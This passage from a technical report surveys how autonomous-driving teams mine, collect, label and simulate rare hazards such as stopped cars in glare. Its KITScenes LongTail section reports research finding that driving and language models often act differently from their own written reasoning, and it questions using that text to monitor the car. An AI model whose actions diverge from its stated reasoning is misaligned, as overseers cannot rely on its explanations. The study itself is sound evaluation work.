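Finally, Liu and Feng suggest making dangerous situations less frequent, so that safety depends less on learning from them. A roadside camera facing away from the sun could detect a stopped car and warn vehicles approaching through the glare. They caution that the extra complexity and delay can lead to worse decisions. The warning also helps only on roads with such a camera.

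## Finding rare cases in recorded driving

To train on targeted clips, as in the Li Auto experiments, a team must first search recorded driving for the few clips worth labelling or training on. Engineers call this search data mining. A stopped car in glare is especially hard to find this way, because a car the system doesn't detect won't trigger it to save the recording.

### From recording to retraining

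*An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) divides the work between the car, which screens what it records, and the company's servers, which search, label, train and test. The usual order is:

1. Record: the car keeps its latest sensor data in a buffer and overwrites it as it drives.
2. Trigger: software in the car reacts to some sign of trouble, such as hard braking, and saves the seconds before and after it.
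3. Upload: the car sends the saved clip to the company.
4. Filter: larger and slower models on the company's servers discard most of the clips.
5. Label: people or automatic labelling software mark what the clip contains and what the car should have done.
6. Retrain: engineers add the labelled clips to the training data and train a new version.
7. Check: they test it on clips it has not seen, on ordinary driving and on old failures. Failures after release restart the loop.

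The trigger has to come before the upload because driving produces too much data to send it all. According to NVIDIA, an early Tesla collection of about a million ten-second clips took up 1.5 petabytes, or 1.5 gigabytes per clip. At that rate, an hour of driving produces 540 gigabytes, so a customer's car has to delete nearly all of it.

Some test fleets store complete logs, which engineers can search again when they have a new question. Customer fleets cover many more miles, but their cars save data only when a trigger fires, so engineers can't use a new trigger to search earlier driving.

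### What each trigger finds and misses

| Trigger | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Driver takeover | Situations the driver thought unsafe | Hazards the driver didn't see, and everything in cars without a driver |
| Hard braking | Near misses and late reactions | Cars that drive on without braking |
| Car's plan differs from the driver's action | Hazards that only one of them noticed | Hazards that neither noticed |
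| Sensors or models disagree | Objects that one detects and another doesn't | Blind spots they share |
| High model uncertainty | Faint or ambiguous objects | Confident mistakes |
| Unusual embedding | New kinds of scene | Rare combinations of familiar things, and small objects |
| Text query over video | Whatever an engineer can describe | Whatever nobody thought to describe, or the recording doesn't show |

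TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reports that Tesla's team used more than 200 triggers of this kind, including ones for disagreement between cameras, disagreement between camera and radar, tunnel entrances, and cars carrying objects on top. The comparison between camera and radar is the most promising of these for finding cases of a stopped car in glare, provided the radar hasn't filtered out the car as a stationary object. Teslas built without radar can't make this comparison.

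Model uncertainty is the wrong tool for this case. A detector proposes objects and gives each one a confidence score. If it proposes nothing inside the white patch, it reports no uncertainty about the stopped car. A network that directly estimates whether the lane is blocked does no better. In the earlier example of 1,000 glare images, its estimate p was 0.1 per cent. Engineers often measure uncertainty by entropy:

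H = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 50 per cent and about 0.011 bits when p is 0.1 per cent, so this clip would rank near the bottom of the list. Comparing the outputs of several networks for disagreement helps only if the networks have learned different things, and networks trained on the same recordings often miss the same cases.

Comparing a model's predictions with what happened next works better. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), a conference talk, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, lists constant comparison of this kind as one of three ways to select clips, along with explicit triggers and small networks that detect particular scenarios. If the model predicts an open lane and a stopped car emerges from the glare two seconds later, software can flag the earlier prediction as wrong even though no model was unsure and nobody braked hard.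 The method needs a clear view at some point, so it misses the hazard if the car passes without ever detecting it.

A network can summarise an image as a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar images get similar embeddings. Searching for unusual embeddings can turn up a bear on a residential street, but will probably miss a stopped car in glare, because the image resembles ordinary glare. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) uses a language model to extract the elements of each scene from written descriptions, scores an element higher the less often it occurs, and has people verify the top-ranked scenes. "Glare" and "stationary car" would each get a modest score, so this method could also miss the combination unless engineers counted pairs of elements.

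Engineers can also search for the combination directly with a text query. The simpler method compares the embedding of a sentence with the embeddings of images, but Guillen-Perez (2025) points out in *Semantic-Drive* that this often fails to distinguish a pedestrian on the pavement from one in the lane. The other method uses a language model to turn the sentence into a short program that searches the tracks of detected objects. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026) takes this approach and adds visual checks for things that tracks don't show. It also lists missing detections among the faults of the tracks, and a program can't find a stopped car that has no track.

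Engineers can partly avoid this by writing a query that doesn't depend on what the camera saw during the glare. The query can use time, position and heading to find drives towards a low sun, then look for a stationary vehicle later in the clip or in another car's recording of the same place.

### Why a good filter returns mostly false alarms

Suppose a million clips contain 10 true cases. A filter that finds 99 per cent of true cases (99 per cent recall) will return 9.9 of them on average. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,990 clips, it will return about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one returned clip in a thousand is a true case. A reviewer who spends a minute on each returned clip will need about 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work, to check them all.

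A second stage makes the review practical. A slower but better model examines the 10,000 clips first. If it keeps 90 per cent of the true cases and passes 2 per cent of the false ones, the reviewer gets about 209 clips, of which about 9 are real, and finishes in three and a half hours. This loses one true case on average, and the slow model processes only a hundredth of the original collection.

The saving depends on the 2 per cent holding for clips that the first filter wrongly passed, which are harder than clips picked at random. If the two models make similar mistakes, the second might pass half of the false alarms, which leaves 83 hours of work. The second model also can't recover a case that the first discarded, so the first stage should let doubtful clips through. In Guillen-Perez's system, an object detector keeps anything with a confidence above 0.15, and vision-language models then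 check whether, for instance, a "person" is really a poster. But if one of these models reports a rare object that neither the detector nor another model found, the system marks it for rejection or manual review, which could easily happen to a faint car in glare.

In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used written rules and multimodal language models to find rare cases in 6,391,012 miles of driving logs from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. The search returned 6,888 miles, or about 0.1 per cent, and human reviewers kept 30 per cent of the results.

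That is far better than one in a thousand, for two reasons. The search covered broad categories such as construction zones, debris and aggressive cut-ins, which together were about 30 times as common as the cases in the invented example. It also wrongly flagged only about 0.075 per cent of the miles, compared with 1 per cent of the clips in the invented example.

Xu and colleagues conclude that such events make up less than 0.03 per cent of daily driving. That figure includes only events that the search found and the reviewers confirmed. The true share could be higher, because the search rules depend on automatic labels for detected and tracked objects and may have missed many events. None of the published criteria mentions sun glare, although one covers pedestrians who are hard to see because of weather or an obstruction.

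### How much does a search miss?

Reviewing what a filter returns shows its false alarms, but measuring its recall, the share of true cases it finds, requires knowing every true case in the collection. That usually means looking at all of it. For *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), annotators searched all 423,798 images from eleven public driving datasets for 90 rare classes, such as harvesters, wheelchairs and fog. At more than a minute per image, the work took over 7,000 hours, spread over eight months.

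The SearchAD paper also tests how well existing models find these classes. It uses R-precision, which checks only as many results as there are images of the class. If 10 images contain a cat, R-precision is the share of those 10 that appear in the first 10 results. The best text search averaged 17.9 per cent over the 90 classes. With five example photographs instead of text, the best model scored about 11 per cent. Further training on SearchAD's labels raised one model's text-search score from 11.9 to 15.6 per cent.

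Small objects were the main difficulty. On a related score from 0 to 100 that covers the whole ranking, the same model got 13.5 for the largest third of objects and 1.5 for the smallest third. Searches for cows also returned traffic signs with a cow on them, and the best model mistook dirty windscreens for fog. A team that uses such a search to collect examples of fog may therefore train its system partly on dirty windscreens. Glare is not among the 90 classes, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well any of these models find it.

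An engineer can look past the tenth result, so these scores understate what a patient search can find. They are still hard to reconcile with the 96.6 per cent recall that Guillen-Perez reports for his system on nuScenes, against 47.5 per cent for CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. The two studies use different measures. R-precision limits the number of results a search may return, but plain recall doesn't, so a filter that returned every clip would have a recall of 100 per cent. Guillen-Perez also searched for broader hazards, and others have yet to reproduce the results in his single-author preprint. The SearchAD figures are safer for planning estimates.

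### nuReasoning: mining by what the car did

SearchAD looks for objects and scenes in single images. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mines whole situations from the logs of Motional, a driverless-car developer, and describes each stage of the process.

Motional's engineers had already filtered the logs, which the team cut into more than 100,000 clips of 30 seconds. Despite this filtering, 44.3 per cent of the scenario labels were "normal driving". The team then used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a vision-language model from Google, to examine each clip's front-camera footage at one frame per second. They prompted the model to describe the scene and the car's behaviour, list anything unusual, decide whether each unusual element changed what the car did, judge danger and rarity, and give a score from 1 to 10.

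| Score | Meaning | Share of the final dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Normal driving | Excluded |
| 3–4 | Something unusual, but no real effect on the car | Excluded |
| 5–6 | The car clearly adjusts, for example by yielding or slowing | 81.3% |
| 7–8 | Elevated risk, such as strong braking or an evasive lane change | 18.3% |
| 9–10 | Imminent collision or a highly unusual hazard | 0.4% |

An unusual element can raise a clip's score above 4 only if it changes the car's behaviour. A horse in a field scores at most 4, while a horse that makes the car stop scores at least 5. This rule removes many clips that are odd but irrelevant to driving.

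The rule also excludes some failures. The prompt's limited-visibility category includes glare, fog and spray on the sensors, but a car qualifies if it slows down for glare and not if it drives into the glare at a steady speed, which may be the mistake that engineers need to find. Gemini also receives only the camera image, so it can't identify a stopped car hidden by glare. The mined clips therefore probably over-represent hazards that the car detected.

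Human experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.7 per cent of them. They marked the moment when the car had to decide, and the team cut a new clip from 10 seconds before it to 10 seconds after. The final dataset has 20,000 clips, and only about 80 are in the top score range. Gemini models drafted explanations of what the car did and how risky the alternatives would have been. Experts agreed with 84.7 per cent of the uncorrected drafts about decisions and 76.1 per cent of those about alternatives.

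Experts never saw the clips that scored below 5, so the pipeline's recall is unknown. The team could estimate it by checking a random sample of those clips. If about 75,000 clips fell below the threshold and a sample of 1,000 contained 20 real cases, the filter would have missed about 1,500. Random sampling doesn't work for cases as rare as 10 in a million, because even if the filter had missed all 10, a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including one. For cases that rare, the team would have to plant known examples among the clips and count how many the filter returns.

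Training on nuReasoning's labelled clips improved the scores of an open vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about driving decisions rose from 53.6 to 70.0 per cent, and its score on the risks of alternative actions rose from 44.7 to 81.6 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which chose the clips, did poorly without such training, scoring 54.9 and 38.3 per cent, but it is presumably easier to recognise that a car braked than to judge whether it should have.

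Huang and colleagues also trained a planner, nuVLA, and scored its proposed paths from 0 to 100 for safety, progress, comfort and similarity to the recorded path. Trained on the recorded paths alone, it scored 65.0. Adding the written explanations and spatial labels as training targets raised the score to 73.1 and reduced the average position error over five seconds from 1.94 to 1.56 metres. All versions used the same clips, so this gain comes from richer labels.

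The planner scored only 52.6 on the nuReasoning test after training on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark without a special focus on rare cases. The best version trained on nuReasoning scored 72.7 on NAVSIM, compared with 82.0 for the version trained on NAVSIM. The datasets also differ in sensors and other respects, but the results suggest that a team should add mined clips to ordinary driving data rather than replace it. All of these planning tests were open-loop.

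### How companies use the clips they find

Finding a failure helps only if the next version of the software handles it. Elluswamy calls evaluation the hardest of the problems he discusses. A random sample from the fleet is mostly uneventful motorway driving, so Tesla uses its mined clips to build a balanced test set as well as to train. It also reruns old failures with the newest network. In one of his examples, the original car passed rather close to a pedestrian, while the newer network began to move over as soon as the pedestrian appeared from behind a parked car. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) likewise reports that Tesla updates its unit tests along with the data and runs them before the new network goes back to customers' cars in shadow mode.

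Waymo's cars usually have nobody at the wheel, so the company can't rely on driver takeovers to flag cases. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a separate model called the Critic searches the driverless logs for poor driving. The company then generates better behaviour for the same situation and trains on that instead of the original driving. It tests the result in simulation and releases it only after a safety review.

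Waymo writes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that without a good Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". The risk remains even with a good Critic, because Waymo builds the Critic and the driving software from the same foundation model, so they could share a blind spot. Waymo also uses reports from passengers and local residents, which are more independent.

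Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, describes a tool called Meteor in *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026). Meteor starts from a failure and proposes a cause, for example that the software gives too little weight to small, low obstacles that blend into the road. It then writes text queries to find similar scenes and checks whether the software fails there too. If the software does fail, the scenes become training examples. This is a sensible way to tell a systematic weakness from a chance failure, but Mobileye gives no figures for how many cases Meteor finds or misses.

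With more failures than anyone can label, a team also has to choose. *DriveFoundry* (2026) defines the value of a label as the expected improvement in driving after retraining with it:

gain = expected driving score after retraining − driving score before

Nobody can calculate in advance how much every clip would improve the driving system, so *DriveFoundry* sets priorities by the severity of the failure, how well the data already cover the scene, disagreement between models and the cost of labelling. It then measures the actual gain in closed-loop tests. A clip in which every model missed a stopped car in glare would rank low on disagreement. It would rank high on severity, but only after something else, such as a crash report or a later clear view, had revealed the failure.

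## Collecting rare cases on purpose

Data mining can find only what a car has already recorded. If a team needs 200 recordings of a stopped car in low sun and its logs contain three, it has to record the rest itself by driving where and when low sun occurs and staging the stopped car where there is no other traffic.

### Choosing what to record

The usual plan is a grid in which each cell combines a condition, a hazard and a road type. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) describes a small dataset built on a similar grid. It covers each of four routes (campus, highway, residential and rural) in fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light, plus one well-lit campus drive, for a total of 25 cells. The grid has no separate dimension for hazards, and adding one would multiply the number of cells.

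A hypothetical collection plan might cover five conditions (clear air, low sun ahead, fog, dust and spray), four hazard settings (none, a stopped car, a pedestrian and lost cargo) and three road types. That makes 60 combinations, and recording each one 20 times would give 1,200 recordings. The 15 combinations without a hazard can be recorded on public roads. The other 45 need a test track, because staging hazards in real traffic would be dangerous.

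The low-sun cells take the longest. At 35 degrees north, roughly the latitude of the Arizona crash, the sun sinks about 12 degrees an hour near the horizon around the equinox, so it spends about 50 minutes of each evening below 10 degrees. If a run and its reset take 10 minutes, the team gets five runs in the evening and five more after sunrise, facing the other way. The nine cells that combine low sun with a hazard need 180 runs, or 18 clear days. Splitting them more finely multiplies the work:

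| Low-sun cells | Number of cells | Runs | Clear days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hazards, three road types | 9 | 180 | 18 |
| Also three sun heights | 27 | 540 | 54 |
| Also clean and dirty windscreen | 54 | 1,080 | 108 |
| Also light and dark obstacle | 108 | 2,160 | 216 |

The track's direction also limits the number of usable days. If it runs due west, the sun sets within 5 degrees of that direction on only about 20 days around each equinox, or about 40 days a year. At that rate, the last plan in the table would take more than five years, even if it were never cloudy.

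Engineers can shrink such a grid by requiring only that every pair of values appears at least once. Nine well-chosen cells out of the 108 are enough, which brings the work back to 18 days. The other 99 combinations go unrecorded, so the team could miss a failure that happens only when a dark car, a dirty windscreen and a very low sun occur together.

Cases without a hazard need to be collected as carefully as dangerous ones. If every stopped car in glare comes from the test track and every open road in glare comes from public streets, a network can learn to recognise the track instead of the car. The team therefore needs recordings of the empty track in the same light, and it should reserve some locations for testing the network.

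Fog is harder to plan for than sun glare. Sheeny, De Pellegrin and colleagues (2020) recorded fog for *RADIATE*, a radar dataset from Heriot-Watt University, whenever they happened to encounter it, because, they write, it is infrequent in most places and very hard to predict. Heavy snowfall could block their sensors within three minutes. A team can travel to find bad weather, as Bijelic and colleagues did in northern Europe, or wait for it on a fixed route. For *Boreas*, Burnett, Yoon and colleagues (2022) repeated one route in Toronto for a year. Waiting is slower, but it also yields clear-weather recordings of the same places, which help with labelling.

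### Fog chambers and test tracks

A fog chamber makes fog on demand and measures it. The chamber that the French institute CEREMA runs in Clermont-Ferrand is 30 metres long, 5.5 metres wide and 2 metres high, according to *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019). It can produce fog with small droplets (radiation fog) or large ones (advection fog). An instrument called a transmissometer measures the fraction T of light that survives a path of length L, and the visibility distance follows from the fog model given earlier:

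V = L · ln(20) / ln(1/T)

If half the light remains after 10 metres, for example, visibility is about 43 metres. In a test by Li and colleagues in this chamber, visibility rose from 10 metres to more than 300 as the fog dispersed over about 10 minutes. Filling the chamber once therefore produces a wide range of fog densities, but each lasts only briefly.

The short length of the chamber limits what such a test can show. A car at the far end is only 30 metres away. To make it as faint as a car 100 metres away in fog with 100 metres of visibility, the operators have to thicken the fog until visibility is 30 metres. The two cars then have the same contrast, but the nearer one covers about 11 times as many pixels, so a detector that finds it could still miss the distant car on a motorway.

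*LIBRE* (2020), a comparison of lidars, ran tests at the Japanese research institute JARI, where fog fills a 200-metre track at visibilities from 10 to 80 metres. The team changed lidars during the 10 minutes or so it took to refill the track with fog. JARI also has a movable 6-kilowatt xenon lamp to simulate the sun. Its peak intensity is 350 million candela, which makes it brighter than direct midday sun (about 100,000 lux) at distances below about 60 metres. *LIBRE* reports that strong light left almost no lidar data from the targets, the road or the wall ahead, but adds that such strong light is not expected at the horizon. The result is therefore only weak evidence that lidar fails at sunset, and it mainly shows that an artificial sun can be unrealistically strong.

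Artificial rain has its own flaws. One of the lidars at JARI detected "rain pillars", presumably columns of water under the nozzles, which natural rain doesn't form. A network could learn to recognise these pillars, just as it could a test track. Teams can at least repeat a test exactly on the indoor track in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023), at the CARISSMA centre in Ingolstadt, which produces rain at set intensities from 16 to 98 millimetres an hour over an area of 50 by 4 metres.

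Researchers can also work at model scale. *A New Real-World Video Dataset for the Comparison of Defogging Algorithms* (2023) used stop motion to film a small remote-controlled car in a fog chamber. The researchers stopped the car at each position, recorded it in clear air, then added fog and recorded again as the fog thinned. They joined frames of equal fog density into videos, which show the same movement with and without fog. Two real drives can't be matched this closely. But stop motion leaves out motion blur, and a model scene doesn't have the depth of a real road.

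Researchers therefore need to check fog-chamber data against natural fog, but they often do not. *Fog-FWL* (2026), for example, is a dataset that records the whole returning lidar signal to recover objects hidden by fog. It leaves natural fog and more varied objects to future work.

To test hazards at speed, a team needs an outdoor track and a soft target, such as a foam car that comes apart when the test car hits it. A truck driving on dry gravel can produce the dust, but every plume is different, so the team has to measure the dust's density on each run.

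### Labelling what the camera cannot see

An annotator can't mark a car hidden by a white patch in an image, so the label has to come from another sensor or from a recording made at another time.

For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove in Switzerland in fog, rain, snow and darkness, then drove the same routes by day in clear weather. Software matched the two series of GPS positions as whole sequences, choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance. This handles routes that loop back on themselves better than matching each image to the nearest position.

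Annotators then labelled each of the 4,006 bad-weather images in two stages:

1. They marked every pixel whose class was beyond doubt from the image alone, and left the rest blank.
2. They looked at the matching clear image and the surrounding video, filled in what these revealed and corrected mistakes. Anything still unclear stayed blank and plays no part in training or testing.

Pixels whose label changed between the stages form a mask of "invalid" regions, where the image alone was not enough to label them. One of ACDC's tests uses this mask to reward a network for being confident where the image is clear and unsure where it isn't. A driving system needs to make the same distinction, because it should drive more slowly when it can't see the road than when it can see that the road is empty.

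The method took an average of 3.3 hours per image and about 13,000 hours for the whole set, which is more than seven working years for one person. The results suggest that the labels were worth having. A network trained on clear-weather images scored 38.0 out of 100 for how well its labelled regions overlapped the correct ones. One way of adapting such a network with unlabelled bad-weather images raised the score to 45.7, but at least four others lowered it.

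A clear image from a repeated drive shows where the road, buildings and signs are, but it doesn't show the stopped car in this report's main example, because the image was taken on a different day. If glare hides the car throughout the original video, only another sensor can supply the label.

Some of the same researchers took that step in a later dataset, MUSES. Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues recorded other sensors alongside the camera and used them to improve the labels of 2,500 images from difficult conditions. Sheeny and colleagues went further and drew boxes around objects directly on radar images, after checking the matching camera images. People find radar images hard to read, so the team wrote a new tool that displayed the sensors together. In fog or snow, the camera images are a less reliable check, and an object that reflects radar poorly can go unlabelled without anyone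 noticing.

When a team stages a hazard such as a stopped car, it can use precise positioning to label the car even in images where glare hides it completely. The satellite, inertial and wheel measurements in *Boreas* locate the recording car to within about 5 centimetres in good conditions, though the error can reach 20 to 40 centimetres between tall buildings. If the stopped car carries similar equipment, software can calculate where it belongs in every image. At 100 metres, a sideways error of 5 centimetres moves the label by little more than a pixel on a high-resolution camera. An error of a tenth of a degree in the recording car's measured direction matters more, because it moves the label by the equivalent of 17 centimetres.

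Such labels can also mislead a network. Saturated pixels don't show whether a car is there, so the network can learn from them only how often one is, and a car is there far more often on a test track than on the road. A team should therefore record what was in the lane separately from whether the camera could have shown it.

### What the public datasets contain

Most teams start from data that others have published. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collected unusual objects from such data. Its software grouped lidar points into objects, projected these onto the camera image, and deleted background and anything that an ordinary detector recognised. For ONCE, a Chinese collection of a million scenes, this left about a tenth of the scenes for people to examine, and they kept 1,057. Standard detectors found at most 12.8 per cent of the objects by average recall, CODA's main measure.

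In principle, this pipeline could find a stopped car in glare, because lidar would register the car and the camera-based detector would not. However, it also deletes objects that a second camera network labels as background, including sky. That network could easily label the white patch where the car is as sky, and the pipeline would then delete the car. A team that adapts the method for glare should turn off this deletion step wherever the image is saturated.

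*WOD-E2E*, which Xu and colleagues mined from Waymo's logs, has labels for driving decisions. At a critical moment in each scene, human raters choose three possible five-second paths and score them from 0 to 10, with deductions for danger, illegality, late reactions, needless braking and inefficiency. If a model's path stays close to a rated path, the model earns that path's score. At higher speeds, "close" means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds. Outside those limits the score falls quickly, but never below 4.

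Several rated paths suit rare cases better than a single recorded one, because more than one response may be right and the recorded one may be poor. But the score has a floor of 4, so a path into an obstacle can score the same as a harmless path that no rater considered.

The newest set, KITScenes LongTail, comes from Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*.

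| Dataset | Size | Conditions | Sensors | Labels | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIATE | 5 hours, 3 of them labelled | Sun, overcast, night, rain, fog, snow | Stereo camera, lidar, radar | Boxes on radar images | Only 3 labelled minutes of snow |
| ACDC | 4,006 images | Fog, night, rain, snow | Camera, satellite positioning | Class of every pixel, mask of unclear regions | One country, one condition at a time |
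| Boreas | 350 km, 44 drives | Sun, cloud, rain, night, snow | Camera, lidar, radar | Car's position; 3D boxes in sunny weather | Mostly one route, no labelled objects in bad weather |
| CODA | 1,500 scenes, 5,937 objects | 75% clear, 22% cloudy, 4% rainy | Camera, lidar | Boxes around unusual objects | Mostly traffic cones and barriers |
| WOD-E2E | 4,021 segments | Eleven groups of situations, none for weather | Eight cameras | Driven path, scores for alternatives | No lidar |
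| KITScenes LongTail | 1,000 scenarios | Roadworks, accidents, night, bad weather, fast overtaking | Six cameras | Driven path, alternatives, written reasons | One region of Germany |

None of the six has a separate category for low sun. According to the survey *All You Need for Object Detection*, many datasets include night and rain, but fewer document fog, snow, glare or reflections from wet roads. IDD-AW, a set of 5,000 images from the Indian institute IIIT, pairs each colour image with a near-infrared one and covers less orderly roads, but its only conditions are rain, fog, low light and snow. A team that needs footage of stopped cars in glare will probably have to record it itself.

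### KITScenes LongTail: do models do what they say?

Wagner and colleagues recorded around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest for two years from late 2023. They chose routes with many roadworks and intersections, and searched the recordings for bad weather, road closures and accidents. They also counted anything outside roughly the most common 80 per cent of nuScenes, an older dataset, as long-tail. This included night driving, because about 88 per cent of nuScenes is daytime, and overtaking or changing lanes above 100 km/h, because speeds in nuScenes only reach about 60 km/h. Both are ordinary on a German motorway, so "long-tail" here partly means rare in nuScenes.

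The resulting dataset has 1,000 nine-second scenarios, with 500 for training, 100 for validation and 400 for testing. Each has an instruction, such as "overtake truck driving on the right", and experts explained the driver's actions in English, Spanish or Chinese. A model receives the first four seconds and plans the next five.

Many newer driving models generate written reasoning before they plan a path. To test whether the path follows the text, Wagner and colleagues extracted the steering and acceleration described in the text for the first three seconds and the last two, then compared these four actions with those in the planned path. A scenario counts as fully coherent only if all four match.

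They also scored the paths from 0 to 10 by similarity to reference paths. A path like the expert's scores up to 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed scores up to 7, a safe manoeuvre that ignores the instruction scores up to 4, and a crash scores 0. Finally, they fed the stated actions into a simple model of the car's movement and scored the resulting path. The table shows seven of the ten models.

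| Model | Fully coherent scenarios | Single actions that match | Score of planned path | Score of stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 14.0% | 56% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| OneVL | 39.1% | 77% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| AutoVLA | 28.6% | 59% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50.3% | 67% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| Molmo2-ER | 2.7% | 50% | 2.15 | 3.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.9% | 73% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.7% | 61% | 3.57 | 3.89 |

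Even the most coherent model's actions differed from its own text at least once in half of the scenarios. This measure is strict, because a model that followed each action 77 per cent of the time, with independent slips, would follow all four in only about 35 per cent of scenarios. The second column of figures is therefore a fairer summary, and it still shows that these models did not carry out between a quarter and a half of the actions in their text. Misread text probably explains little of this, because the software that extracts the actions recognised 99 per cent of reworded English commands in a separate test.

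Eight of the ten models scored better on their stated actions than on their planned paths. The exceptions, Alpamayo 2 and its predecessor, Alpamayo 1.5, were also the best planners. When Wagner and colleagues removed the reasoning from four driving models, the scores hardly changed, and three rose slightly. When they turned the Alpamayo models' reasoning into gibberish, the planned paths stayed largely sensible.

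Wagner and colleagues conclude that written reasoning deserves more trust than people commonly assume, because it usually describes the better plan. This is a good reason to let the text control the car, but it gives little support for using the text to check a car it doesn't control. A model could output "slow down, the sun is blinding the camera" while the car holds its speed. Written explanations are still useful as training data, since they raised a planner's score in nuReasoning, but an engineer has to judge the path itself.

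The study also claims that reasoning models cope better with its rare scenarios than other driving models. This holds for Alpamayo and OneVL but not for AutoVLA, which scored 3.13, below the 3.29 and 3.52 of two older models without written reasoning. All the planning tests were open-loop, although in a separate comparison the scores correlated moderately with closed-loop results (0.59, where 1 is perfect).

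### How a collection can mislead

A dataset's size says little if its images come from a few places and days. Suppose a team has n images in groups of m, one group for each foggy morning, and images from the same morning correlate with strength r. They are worth about as much as this many independent images:

n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

With 1,000 images from 10 mornings and r = 0.3, the effective sample size is about 33. Sakaridis and colleagues allowed no geographical overlap between ACDC's training and test images, to keep a network from scoring well on familiar places. Lisus, Leung and Barfoot (2026) show why this matters in *Boreas Road Trip*, which extended *Boreas* to nine routes and 643 kilometres. They found that many leading methods for tracking a car's position had overfitted to simple surroundings and did much worse on the harder roads.

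The weather in a dataset is often milder than its label suggests, because in the worst weather crews stay home and sensors stop working. When Sheeny and colleagues replaced a good-weather training set with a smaller one that included bad weather, one radar-based object detector's score in snow rose from 5.5 to 12.8, but a larger detector's score fell from 11.2 to 8.1. Their dataset, RADIATE, has only three labelled minutes of snow, too few to support a conclusion.

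ACDC has the opposite bias because it includes only stretches where the condition was intense. It also covers one condition at a time, so all its foggy images were taken in daytime without rain or snow. This lets researchers compare conditions without mixing their effects, but it leaves out the combinations that are scarcest in other datasets.

Collections also favour hazards that people can see. In *WOD-E2E*, raters mark the critical moment as the first frame in which the event is apparent in the camera images and the car has begun to react. They therefore mark a hazard hidden by glare late, once it has emerged from the glare, or never. Xu and colleagues support their claim that their scenes are rare by having a Gemini model rate scenes from several datasets, but Gemini had also helped to find some of the scenes in theirs, so the comparison is partly circular.

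Data collected this way contains almost no actual collisions, because crews drive carefully and a safety driver takes over before impact. KITScenes LongTail includes accidents that its car passed, but annotators drew the crash paths it uses for scoring. The training data therefore contains many hazards that were avoided but few that ended in a crash, which gives a network little evidence of when a reaction comes too late. Hitting soft targets on a track can supply some of the missing collisions, and editing hazards into recorded scenes, as in ExceptionDrive, can supply hazards without anyone having to drive at them.

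## Simulating rare cases

The most detailed low-sun plan in the previous section would take 216 clear days on a test track. Simulation can produce as many recordings far faster. Engineers can add fog or glare to real recordings, build scenes in a game engine, turn real footage into a scene that a simulated car can drive through, or use a world model to generate the sensor data. All four methods have some domain gap, a difference between simulated and real data that keeps results on one from carrying over to the other.

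### Adding fog or glare to real recordings

The cheapest method keeps a real recording and changes only the air. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used it to make Foggy Cityscapes from clear-weather street scenes. The fog model needs the distance to every pixel, which the team had to estimate from a stereo camera. Their software processes one frame like this:

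1. It calculates a depth map from the disparity, the number of pixels by which each object shifts between the left and right images. Depth is the focal length times the spacing of the cameras, divided by the disparity.
2. It repairs the map. Where the left and right images disagree in colour, it deletes the depth. It then divides the picture into about 2,000 patches and fits a flat surface to the depths in each. A patch with too few valid depths takes its surface from a nearby patch of similar colour.
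3. It converts depth into distance along the line of sight, which is longer towards the edges of the picture.
4. It calculates from the distance how much of each pixel's light gets through the fog.
5. It smooths the result so that its edges follow the edges of objects in the colour image.

Finally, the software estimates the brightness of the fog from the picture and mixes it into each pixel, more strongly where less light gets through.

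Small depth errors can greatly distort simulated fog, and the fog is least accurate for distant cars, which matter most at high speed. If a stereo camera has lenses 20 cm apart and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a stopped car with a disparity of 8 pixels is 50 metres away. Fog with 100 metres of visibility leaves 22 per cent of the car's contrast, but a disparity error of one pixel would change that to 18 or 26 per cent, depending on the direction of the error. At 100 metres the disparity is only 4 pixels, and the same error gives about 2 or 9 per cent instead of 5.

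Adding fog to a clear image doesn't move any objects in it, so the image's labels remain valid. Sakaridis and colleagues made 550 carefully refined foggy images with detailed labels and 20,000 more without detailed labels. For these 20,000, they ran a network trained on clear weather on the original pictures and used its output as the labels. Training on the synthetic fog significantly improved results on 101 photographs of real fog, while removing fog from the images with software helped only marginally. *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2018) added unlabelled photographs of real fog to the training, which further improved results in dense fog, although the labelled test set had only 16 dense-fog scenes.

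Hahner and colleagues applied the idea to lidar in 2021. For each point in a clear-weather scan, their method calculates the two reflections described earlier, from the object and from the fog. If the fog's reflection is stronger, the method moves the point to the fog. Training on these altered scans significantly improved detection in real fog. The simulation also depends on droplet size, which many simulators ignore. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) found that the usual shortcut of simulating fog from visibility alone overestimated detection in moderate fog, though the results stayed comparable.

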